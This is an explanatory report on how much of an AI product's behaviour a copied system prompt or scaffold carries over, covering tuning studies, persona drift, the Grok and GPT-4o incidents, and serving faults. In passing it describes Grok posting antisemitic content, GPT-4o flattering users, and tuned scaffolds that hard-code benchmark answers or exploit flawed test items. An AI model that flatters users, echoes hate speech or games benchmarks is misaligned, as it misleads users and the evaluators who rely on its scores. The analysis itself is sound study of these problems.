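Two extra tests divide each gain into three parts. The first gives the original scaffold as much computation as the tuned one uses, for instance by running it ten times and taking the majority answer. The second disables anything in the tuned scaffold that exploits a peculiarity of the benchmark. Suppose the original scores 40%, the original with extra computation 46%, the tuned scaffold 70%, and the tuned scaffold without its shortcuts 52%. The total gain is 30 percentage points. Extra computation accounts for 6 of them (46 − 40) and overfitting to the benchmark for 18 (70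 − 52). The remaining 6 (52 − 46) may be a general improvement.

On average across the 21 combinations, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, which leaves 32%. The shares varied widely between benchmarks. The table gives averages across models for Meta-Harness, the method with the most combinations.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
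|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a text simulation | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| LiveMath | Multiple-choice research mathematics | 78% | 10% | 12% |
| CREATE | Producing many varied ideas | 0% | 75% | 26% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 6% | 7% | 87% |

The remainder is an upper limit, because the AI agent that looks for shortcuts can miss some, even when a person checks its proposals. Even in software repair, which looks like the best case with a remainder of 87%, the tuned scaffold did worse than the original on new tasks for two of the four models. For both of those models, the whole gain had been counted in the remainder.

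The most extreme result came from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a tiny model, on ALFWorld. The proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, expanded the scaffold from 66 lines of code to 503. The new code included a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object and fixed recipes, such as taking an object to the fridge to cool it. The finished scaffold completed every tuning task without calling Qwen.

Any model would get the same score in that scaffold, and its transfer ratio could be 1. So a high ratio doesn't show that a scaffold is well designed or that it brings out a model's ability. Here the scaffold did carry capability, but it was Opus 4.8's knowledge of household tasks, written down as rules. The rules even covered task types that Ding and colleagues had kept out of the tuning set, probably because Opus already knew the benchmark. They describe this as distillation from the stronger proposer, though it happens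 through code rather than training.

LiveMath shows that such knowledge can have little value. In 21 of its 35 tuning questions, one option says that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. That option was the right answer all 21 times, and all three tuning methods found this pattern. The test questions had the same flaw. With its tuned scaffold, Qwen3.5-0.8B correctly answered all 53 test questions that included such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

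Someone who obtains a scaffold with impressive scores can check it for built-in answers by running a very weak model in it. If the score barely falls, the scaffold contains the answers. A coding product such as Claude Code can rely less on built-in answers, because its users bring their own tasks. Its gains are more likely to come partly from extra computation, such as more checks and retries, which any model can use but the copier has to pay for.

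### When a correction does harm

Fixed corrections can fail even on the model they were tuned for. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tuned rules for three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and tested them on two other coding benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. Each model had its own rules in each scaffold, so the study measures transfer between tasks, not between models. Scores rose in all twelve comparisons, by 1.1 to 7.9 points, but the confidence intervals for the gains of the two highest-scoring systems include zero.

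Each rule has a trigger, such as the agent being about to finish, and guidance to reconsider a decision in light of the task's requirements, without prescribing what to do. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 76.4% of DeepSWE with these rules and 73.2% without them. When Xia and colleagues kept the triggers and topics but replaced the guidance with a specific correction, the pass rate fell to 65.5%, well below the score with no rules.

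For example, in one draft they told the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures, but a project can have failing tests unrelated to the task. In the final version, they told it to fix the failures its own change caused and report the rest.

A rule changes the pass rate in two ways, by rescuing attempts that would have failed and by spoiling attempts that would have succeeded. If *p* is the pass rate without the rule, *r* the share of failures rescued and *q* the share of successes spoiled, then

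net gain = (1 − *p*)*r* − *pq*

On DeepSWE, *p* was 0.732. The rules rescued about 49% of the failures (*r*) and spoiled about 13% of the successes (*q*), for a net gain of about 3 points. At that pass rate, the rules break even when *q* is 0.37 times *r*. For a model that starts at 22.8%, as Qwen3.5-9B did in MoHA, they break even when *q* is 3.4 times *r*. Weak models therefore have less to lose from a borrowed correction, which fits with Qwen3.5-9B improving in both borrowed scaffolds. A copier with a strong model has more reason to be selective, because there are more successes to spoil.

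### Task knowledge and model-specific corrections

Together, these results suggest that a tuned prompt or scaffold has two kinds of content. Some of it is knowledge about the task, such as where objects are in a simulated house, what went wrong on a similar job, or which chess moves to consider first. The rest corrects one model's habits, like the word limits Anthropic added for Claude Code because Opus 4.7 was wordy.

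Task knowledge should help any model that lacks it and can follow it, but only while the task stays the same. The LiveMath rule, for example, would work for every model but is useless on questions without the flawed option. A correction for a model's bad habit can still help on new tasks, as most of the rules in TransHarness appear to have done, but it won't help a model without that habit and may give it a worse one. None of these studies transferred task knowledge and corrections to another model separately, so this distinction is an inference from their results.

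Some content falls between the two. An explanation of how to call a tool describes the scaffold, and every model needs it to use the tool. Tools and protocols take up more than half of the words in the leaked prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected, so a large part of a typical prompt should carry over to another model if the copier also has the tools.

The corrections in a leaked prompt aren't labelled, but a copier can find some of them by comparing prompts, since several vendors ship a separate one for each model. Instructions that appear in all of a vendor's prompts are more likely to concern the task or the tools, while those in only one are more likely to be corrections. A copier can also remove one line at a time and measure the effect on their own model, as Anthropic did after the complaints about Claude Code.

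A more thorough option is to retune the leaked scaffold for the new model. This doesn't have to take much money or data. The whole chess study cost about $800, and MoHA used fewer than 100 questions to tune each scaffold. In MoHA, a model's own scaffold beat the borrowed one in all six planner pairings and in both tests that swapped the observer.

But tuning on too few tasks can give worse results than not tuning at all. In TransHarness, rules from 25 source tasks lowered DeepSeek's pass rate on DeepSWE by 3.2 points and rules from 50 lowered it by 2.4, while rules from 100 raised it by 3.2. Setting some tasks aside to choose the final version helps only sometimes. When Ding and colleagues tried this with Meta-Harness, scores on new tasks improved in ten combinations of model and benchmark and fell in six. Another method, HarnessCompass, rules out task-specific edits from the start, according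 to Xia and colleagues.

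## How much of an assistant's character is in its system prompt?

A system prompt can change most of what a user notices in the first few messages, including the assistant's name, its tone and the length of its answers. It has less effect on how the assistant responds when a user pushes back or when a situation comes up that the prompt doesn't cover. That behaviour comes mainly from training, so the same prompt can produce a different character in another model.

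### What a prompt can set at once

A prompt works well for anything a developer can state as a fact or a simple rule. It can give the model an identity to claim, ban bullet points or list topics to avoid. These instructions take effect at the next message, and anyone who copies the prompt can reuse them unchanged.

Two faults in Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, showed the limits of this kind of instruction in July 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI models, quotes xAI's explanation. When users asked for Grok's surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt to address both faults.

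The surname was a missing fact, which a sentence in the prompt can supply to any model. Looking up the owner's opinion, however, is a reasoning habit that Grok presumably picked up in training. xAI's fix is therefore specific to one model, like the word limits in Claude Code.

### Trained characters against prompted ones

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compares the two ways of giving a model a character. It uses three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and eleven characters, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a loving one, and one that hides malice in its advice. Each character begins as a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

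The trained character in this study starts out as a prompted one, which training then writes into a small model's weights in two stages. In the first, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of questions in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answers the same questions without the constitution and is then trained to favour the larger model's answers over its own. In the second stage, the small model writes about itself and holds conversations with itself in character, and is trained on 12,000 of these texts.

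Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly models held characters created by prompting, training or activation steering, which pushes a model's internal numbers towards a trait while it runs. They asked the models 500 questions eight times, each time adding a different instruction to drop any role, such as one to answer in a way true to their "real identity". They then used a classifier to predict from each answer which of the eleven characters the model had. Prompted characters were "particularly brittle", and the models often went back to answering as an ordinary helpful assistant. Trained characters held up best on average. Steering did well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen.

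This test is slightly unfair as a measure of prompting, because a model prompted to play a sarcastic assistant does what the user wants when it drops the role on request. A model trained to be sarcastic has no role to drop, because sarcasm is its default. The difference still matters to someone copying a prompt, because the prompt supplies a role but the default behaviour underneath is still that of the copier's own model.

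In a second comparison, GLM 4.5 Air judged which of two answers was more coherent while in character. It preferred trained characters to prompted ones in 89.2% of comparisons for Llama and 93.4% for Qwen, but in only 56.5% for Gemma. The standard error on Gemma's figure is 6.2 points, so the true rate could easily be 50%. Maiya and colleagues suggest that Gemma exaggerates less than the others when prompted to play a role. The quality of a prompted character therefore depended a good deal on the model, even among these three small ones. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the answers for the first stage of training, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

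The models also had different leanings before anyone gave them a character. Maiya and colleagues told each one to adopt whichever of two traits it preferred, without saying which, and repeated this across about 150 traits. Qwen tended to adopt methodical and formal traits, Llama colloquial ones, and Gemma excitable and even anxious ones. The correlation between the models' rankings of the traits averaged 0.44, where 1 would mean the same order, and rose to 0.87 after all three were trained on the loving constitution. The comparison doesn't include models that had the constitution only in their prompts, so a prompt might also have brought them closer together.

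In one of the study's examples, the original Llama was asked where to buy steroids and said it couldn't help. The versions with trained characters also refused, one with a joke about becoming the next Schwarzenegger and another with a comparison to rivers carving stone. Character training changed the style of the refusal, but the refusal seems to come from Llama's earlier training.

The study measured manner, though, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals under pressure. All three models also have fewer than 10 billion parameters. A frontier model might stick to a prompted character better, because its developer has probably trained it to give the system prompt more weight than the user's messages.

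### Personality prompts on other models

*Profile-LLM* (Dai, Shie and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for prompts. It used Llama 3.1 8B to automatically tune a prompt for each of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The resulting prompts read like short character sketches. One for openness, from late in the tuning, has a narrator who leads a mural project in an Indian village.

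Each question describes an everyday situation and offers four responses, two of which fit the trait. A model gets credit only if it chooses a fitting response to both the original question and a paraphrase, so random guessing would score about 0.25. The table averages the scores over the five traits.

| Model | No prompt | Short description of the trait | Prompt tuned on Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt tuned on the model itself |
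|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Borrowed prompts worked on every model in the table except the smallest, and the gains were far larger than the changes in accuracy on chess puzzles. The table also supports the opposite view, that the same words affect models differently. The neuroticism prompt raised Llama's score from 0.16 to 0.87 and Gemma 27B's from 0.32 to 0.99, but it raised the score of Mistral, which is about Llama's size, only from 0.19 to 0.48. Gemma 1B's score fell from 0.42 to 0.31. Dai and colleagues think that it has no grasp of personality to draw on.

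On Gemma 27B, a plain description of the trait did as well as either tuned prompt. Frontier models are much larger, so most can probably play a character from a brief description. If so, a copied persona prompt will produce a recognisable persona in another frontier model, but the copier could have got a similar result by watching the product for an hour and describing its persona.

Choosing an anxious answer from a list of four is also easier than being consistently anxious in open conversation. Maiya and colleagues cite Han and colleagues' finding that persona prompts changed models' self-reports more than their behaviour.

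### How long a prompted character lasts

Prompted characters tend to fade as a conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Li and colleagues suspected that the model gives less attention to the system prompt as other text accumulates. A 1,000-token prompt is half of what the model receives after 1,000 tokens of conversation, and 1% after 99,000. The eight-round figure is a poor guide to current products because it comes from Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, talking to itself. But the same review cites another 2024 study, by Yan and colleagues, in which models gradually stopped following users' constraints and returned to their default behaviour. If a copied prompt fades in this way, the copy returns to the defaults of the model it runs on, not those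 of the model it imitates.

Training doesn't make a character permanent either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured models' internal activity over conversations of up to 15 turns, with no persona prompt, to track their default assistant character. The models stayed close to it when coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the nature of AI.

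Fifteen turns is short for a coding agent, and drift seems worse in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations for drift in long coding sessions. On its scale, where zero means no drift, 17 of the 23 scored at least 0.30, and scores ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 1.00 for Kimi K2.6. The drift was mostly in the models' tone and how they described themselves. Neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning was enough to predict it, and compaction didn't reliably undo it. So a scaffold with good context management can keep a long task going while the model's character still drifts.

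The persona's position in the context may matter too. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents whose persona is no longer in the system prompt but still appears in the conversation. After a user contradicts such an agent, it can seem to return to its persona, and the study treats whether it has really done so as a separate question. Someone who pastes a leaked persona into an ordinary message because they can't access the system prompt would be relying on the same weaker position.

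An agent that works alone for hours has no human to keep it in its role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) proposes that a model in these conditions settles into whatever character its training reinforced most. If that is right, two models given the same copied persona will diverge more the longer they run.

### Grok and three lines of instructions

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the code behind Grok's account on the social network X. Over the next 16 hours, the chatbot posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and xAI then switched it off. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update had mistakenly restored a set of old instructions. xAI ran experiments on the text to find which lines had caused the behaviour.

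xAI named three lines. One told Grok that it was not "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its "core values" and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

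This is a very clear example of a prompt controlling visible behaviour. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a part of its statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That is fair if it means that the weights hadn't changed, but it doesn't show that any model would have written the same posts. xAI's experiments changed the instructions but always used Grok, so they couldn't measure what Grok contributed. None of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews, so the content must have come from the threads and from what Grok had learned. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also thought that training had probably played a role. She pointed to a further instruction in Grok's public prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

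We can only infer how another model would respond to the three lines. It would probably become blunter and more casual, since nearly any model can follow a request about tone. Whether it would also echo extremist posts depends on how strongly its training discourages this.

### GPT-4o and a prompt that wasn't the cause

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

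OpenAI confirmed that the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking" in GPT-4o's system prompt did not cause the model's sycophancy, though the prompt was suspected at first. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had found an antidote. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, published the prompts from before and after the change, which an outsider had extracted. The old prompt contained the line about vibes, and the new one had instructions to be direct and avoid "sycophantic flattery". Willison later added OpenAI's confirmation as a correction, along with other people's reports that the line had been there for much longer.

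OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the April update's sycophancy to training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

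OpenAI says the new prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, but it gives no measurement, and it withdrew the model anyway. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, lists both training techniques and system prompts among the things to improve. OpenAI evidently sees prompts as a real means of control, but it didn't rely on a prompt alone to fix a fault that came from training. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, each involving new training. The model's character changed several times under the same name, and someone with only the prompt couldn't have told which version it belonged to.

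Someone who copied the old prompt would have got an instruction to mirror the user, but not the training that made the model flatter people. Given to another model, that prompt would probably just make the assistant chattier. The new prompt would help only a model that already flatters people, and might not help if it does so strongly.

The line about matching the user's vibe is also very close to Grok's line about reflecting the tone of a post. xAI found that its version helped cause a scandal within a day, while OpenAI's version was apparently in use for some time without one. We can't tell from this comparison how much the model mattered, because the surrounding instructions also differed and Grok was answering public threads that could contain extremist posts. But it does show that someone who copies a line like this can't tell from the wording alone what it will do elsewhere.

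### The document that Claude learned

Richard Weiss tried to extract Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt on the day of the model's release in late November 2025. Claude's output included a section called "soul_overview", as Willison (2025) recounts in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*. Weiss knew that Claude models sometimes invent parts of their system prompts, so he generated the section ten more times, and the only deviation was one missing parenthesis. The whole text is about 14,000 tokens long and describes what Anthropic wants Claude to value and how it should behave.

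Anthropic's main description of Claude's character wasn't in Opus 4.5's system prompt, so someone who copied every word of the prompt would have missed it. Claude could recite the description because training had left the text in the weights. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the extracted text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including through supervised learning. She said that the extracted versions weren't always accurate but that most were "pretty faithful".

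Anthropic published a full version of Claude's constitution on 21 January 2026. The preface to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that the document is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the published Opus 4.5 system prompt, and that Anthropic has released it for anyone to use.

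A copier can therefore put the whole constitution in another model's prompt without any leak. It would take up about twice as much context as Claude Code's prompt and tool definitions. No experiment described here has tried this, but the studies of prompted characters suggest what to expect. GLM 4.5 Air played its characters well enough from ten sentences that Maiya and colleagues used its answers as training data. A strong model with 35,000 tokens of guidance would probably sound a lot like Claude in ordinary conversation.

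Behaviour in new cases is harder to predict. The text Weiss recovered tells Claude to be sceptical when an automated message claims special permissions, and to watch for malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Willison suggests that training on this text could help explain why Opus resists such attacks better than other models. A model that has the text only in its prompt has been told to be careful, but may be no better at recognising an attack. Its developer has also already trained it towards some character, and results from small models suggest that the trained character will usually prevail over the prompted one when the two conflict under pressure.

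### Refusals that come from outside the model

Some of what users take for an assistant's character comes from systems outside both the prompt and the model. A provider can run a classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. It can also limit features by account, for example by the user's age or country. xAI said in a statement on 9 July 2025, quoted by CBS News, that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This suggests a check between the model and the public, though xAI didn't explain how it worked.

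A leaked prompt may mention such checks, for instance in an instruction on how to respond after a filter flags a message. The copier's version has no filter, so the instruction never applies. Safety policy takes up only about 5% of the words in the leaked prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected, and these outside checks may be one reason it is so short. If a copy answers a question that the original product refuses, the copier can't assume that the prompt is incomplete or that the two models have different characters.

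## What do weights, data and infrastructure supply that a copied scaffold lacks?

Someone who copies a frontier lab's scaffold still needs a model to run in it, and that model needs training data and servers. The choice of model usually affects the pass rate most. This is clearest when testers run a lab's new, better model in the same scaffold as the old one.

### A better model in an unchanged scaffold

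*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects SWE-bench Verified scores published up to June 2026. The table shows some of its figures for mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold with only about 100 lines of code, next to the scores developers reported for the same models in their own scaffolds.

| Model | Released | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
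| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 52.8% | 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 64.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 70.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 82.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 82.6% | – |

Anthropic's best score in mini-SWE-agent rose by 24 points in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. Part of the gain reflects the use of a larger class of model, Opus rather than Sonnet, and of extended thinking in the Opus 4.5 run. At medium reasoning effort, Opus 4.5 scored 74.4%. The tasks also come from public code, so the newer model's training data may have included more of the fixes.

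These scores are now out of date, and by April 2026 top scores were close to the benchmark's maximum. Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows a larger and more recent rise. In Codex, GPT-5 solved 49.6% of its tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 62.9% and GPT-5.5 solved 82.2%. But a new release doesn't always score much higher than the last. In Liu and Han's tests, Opus 5.5 barely improved on Opus 5 in Claude Code.

In the table, developers' own scaffolds added 10.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.8 for Sonnet 4 and 4.1 for Opus 4.5. Much of this decline occurred because the later models had fewer failures left to fix. The gains were 23%, 22% and 18% of the tasks that each model failed in mini-SWE-agent. Developers may also have allowed more computation per task in their own tests, so even these percentages could overstate how much their scaffolds helped.

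The choice of scaffold still makes a large difference on Terminal-Bench. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, and the median gap between a model's best and worst result was 13.6 points. A lab's own scaffold could be the best or the worst choice for its model. GPT-5 had its highest score in OpenAI's Codex, but Opus 4.6 had its lowest in Claude Code (58.0%) and its highest in Meta-Harness (76.4%). Gemini 3.1 Pro had its lowest in Google's Gemini CLI (59.4%) and its highest in TongAgents (80.2%). These are public leaderboard entries with different prompts and budgets, and people who enter a specialised scaffold may have tuned it for the benchmark. Even so, these results give little support to the idea that a lab's own scaffold is generally what makes its model good.

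### A common scale for models and scaffolds

A 10-point gain can be easy to achieve on one benchmark and very hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement.

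If a score rises by *b* points each time training compute grows tenfold, and a scaffold adds *d* points, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(*d* ÷ *b*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 10. A scaffold that adds 3 points then gives the same gain as roughly doubling the training compute (10^0.3 ≈ 2), and one that adds 20 points gives the same gain as multiplying it by 100 (10²).

Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would match the benefit of techniques published up to 2023, including prompting methods, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning on better data. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Preparing them usually took less than 1% of the compute of the original training, though some needed much more compute to run. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 in an agent called LATS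 beat GPT-4, which had a basic prompt, so the gain was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

The formula assumes that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, which can't hold near 100%. It is also unreliable when more compute barely helps, because *b* is then close to zero and the factor becomes enormous. For a mathematics model that answered each question many times and took the most common answer, the same method gave a 1.2-million-fold gain. Davidson and colleagues say that some of these estimates look implausibly high.

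Another problem is that a scaffold can make possible a task that the model couldn't do alone. On WebArena, a set of tasks on working websites, Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4o scores 13.1% alone and 54.6% in its best scaffold. More training compute can't give a model a browser, so it makes little sense to convert that difference into compute. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agents instead, though they had little data to do this.

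A compute-equivalent gain also doesn't show how a lab achieved an improvement. With *b* at 10, the 24 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 would equal a 250-fold increase in compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Multiplying that by 250 gives more than 16 times Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4. Anthropic almost certainly didn't increase its compute that much in nine months. Either *b* is much larger than 10 on this benchmark, or much of the gain came from better training methods and data.

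### What the training data contributes

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. The text's quality matters as well as its quantity. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2022 example in which researchers trained the language model PaLM further on scientific papers, cleaned so that the mathematical notation survived. On the two hardest of four science and mathematics benchmarks, the further-trained version with 8 billion parameters beat the ordinary version with 540 billion.

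More recent models also do far better with less compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126, and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scores 148. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 3.6 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5. Better data can explain only part of this, since algorithms and later stages of training also improved, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

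One of those later stages is reinforcement learning in practice environments. Each environment contains a task, a place to act and an automatic check of the result. For example, the task might be to fix a broken program, and a set of tests would check the fix. The model makes many attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier model V3 further, largely with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of R1 took about a fifth more compute in total than V3, and it scores 142 on the index, compared with 133 for V3. R1 also writes out long reasoning before it answers, so part of the gain comes from extra computation at run time. But a copier can't get that part just by telling V3 to think for longer, because training made the long reasoning useful.

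The automatic checks are valuable in themselves. Davidson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a small model learned from a larger one's solutions to programming puzzles. Training on unchecked solutions raised the small model's score from 7.5% to 21.5%, while training only on solutions that the researchers had run and found correct raised it to 38.2%.

Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly use interactive environments to train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into a model's weights. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, says that developers train models in scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenCode. A leaked scaffold may therefore be one that the lab trained its model in, but someone who copies it doesn't get the training tasks, the checks or the results of the training.

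Records of product use are harder to assess. A lab can use them to learn which tasks people bring, where the model fails and which answers users prefer. Guo and colleagues describe systems that use records of deployed agents to update the model and the scaffold together. Such signals can also make a model's behaviour worse. OpenAI found that thumbs-up ratings had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A lab may also be limited in what it can read of its users' conversations. Anthropic says that its privacy controls slowed its search for faults in 2025 because engineers couldn't look at most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

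There seems to be no good public measurement of how much ability a model gains from usage records. The best figures concern feedback from paid human raters. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, learned from about 13,000 written demonstrations and 33,000 comparisons between answers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would otherwise have taken more than 3,900 times as much compute to make people prefer its answers as strongly. They call this estimate overly optimistic because the training targeted that preference, and the model hardly improved on many language benchmarks. Feedback of this kind may improve an assistant's manner more than its ability.

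### The same weights on different servers

Even with the same weights, a model could behave differently, because software on particular chips has to calculate the probability of each possible next token and then pick one. A fault in either step changes what the user sees.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in August and September 2025. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a context window of a million tokens, which made the answers worse. This fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Around 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

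An agent sends so many requests that it soon hits even a rare fault. If 0.8% of requests hit the fault, a task with 100 independent requests has a 55% chance of hitting it at least once. Here the requests weren't independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got many bad answers while others got none.

Another fault gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, so some answers in English contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code had obvious syntax errors. The third fault involved a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

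Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Copiers who run their own servers should expect the same difficulty. If their agent performs badly, the cause may be the servers rather than the scaffold or the model, and a normal benchmark score doesn't rule out a server fault.

Open-weight models allow direct comparisons between providers. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, publishes their weights so that anyone can serve them. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that users kept getting unexpected benchmark scores. Many of these came from wrong sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each token is. The company then found that its own service and another provider's scored very differently on one benchmark. After testing more providers, it concluded that such differences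 were widespread.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends a provider a fixed set of conversations with tool definitions and compares its responses with those from the official service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. In the November 2025 results, Kimi K2 Thinking called a tool 1,958 times on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 times on its faster one and 1,703 times on Fireworks, another provider. Every call on Fireworks was valid, but the model made 13% fewer calls there than on Moonshot's standard service, while Moonshot's two services differed by about 1%. The test doesn't measure how many tasks would fail as a result, but in a long agent task a missing tool call can mean that the model guesses instead of looking something up.

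A chat template turns messages and tool definitions into the text format that the model learned in training. If the template is wrong, the model can receive the right content from a scaffold in the wrong form, which is easy to miss. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Kimi K2's official tool calling on vLLM, an open-source serving program, and recommends versions of the model with updated chat templates.

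Moonshot AI now publishes tests for particular faults. One uses competition mathematics because some errors, such as those from quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory), show up only in long answers. Another checks that the scaffold returns the model's earlier reasoning. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each, which is not much for a company but more than most people would spend on checking a copied agent.

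Prompt caching affects cost rather than behaviour. Take again the 50-step agent that sends 1,275,000 tokens, of which 50,000 are new. At DeepSeek's price for cached text, about 3% of the full rate, the input costs as much as 87,000 full-price tokens. At GLM's cached rate of 29%, it costs as much as 405,000. Without caching, the copier pays the full rate for all 1,275,000 tokens, nearly 15 times as much as with DeepSeek's discount.

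A more obvious gap is that a copied scaffold lacks the tools that run on the provider's servers. The copier can connect a different web search tool, whose results may be better or worse. Someone copying Codex also needs a substitute for OpenAI's compaction service.

### What the gap between open and closed models shows

Anyone can run Codex, OpenCode or mini-SWE-agent with an open-weight model, yet Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models were still about four months behind closed ones. If scaffolds supplied most of a frontier system's ability, that gap should have nearly closed by now.

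That lag is an average over the first five months of 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it catches up with. The average gap on the index was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 are also about 8 points apart on the index, and their scores differed by 24 points when run in mini-SWE-agent.

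The remaining gap therefore seems to come largely from something other than the scaffold. The way Epoch AI tests models is a better reason to think so than the fact that scaffolds are free. Interconnects points out that Epoch AI uses simple standard set-ups. For coding, each model gets a shell, a loop and a fixed number of tokens. Since every model has the same scaffold, a better scaffold can't explain a gap in these tests.

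The same fact limits what we can learn from the four-month figure, which measures a difference between models, while users compare products. The gap between products could be wider if closed models gain more from the scaffolds they were trained in, or narrower if open models benefit more from the extra help. Liu and Han's tests in full coding scaffolds suggest that a gap remains either way, since Opus 5.5 stayed well ahead of every open-weight model on the hard tasks.

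Some of open models' lag could come from poor serving, which is a problem of infrastructure rather than weights. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, warns that people who test open models through outside providers may get degraded versions. Epoch AI ran some of the models on its own list through two such providers, Fireworks and Together.

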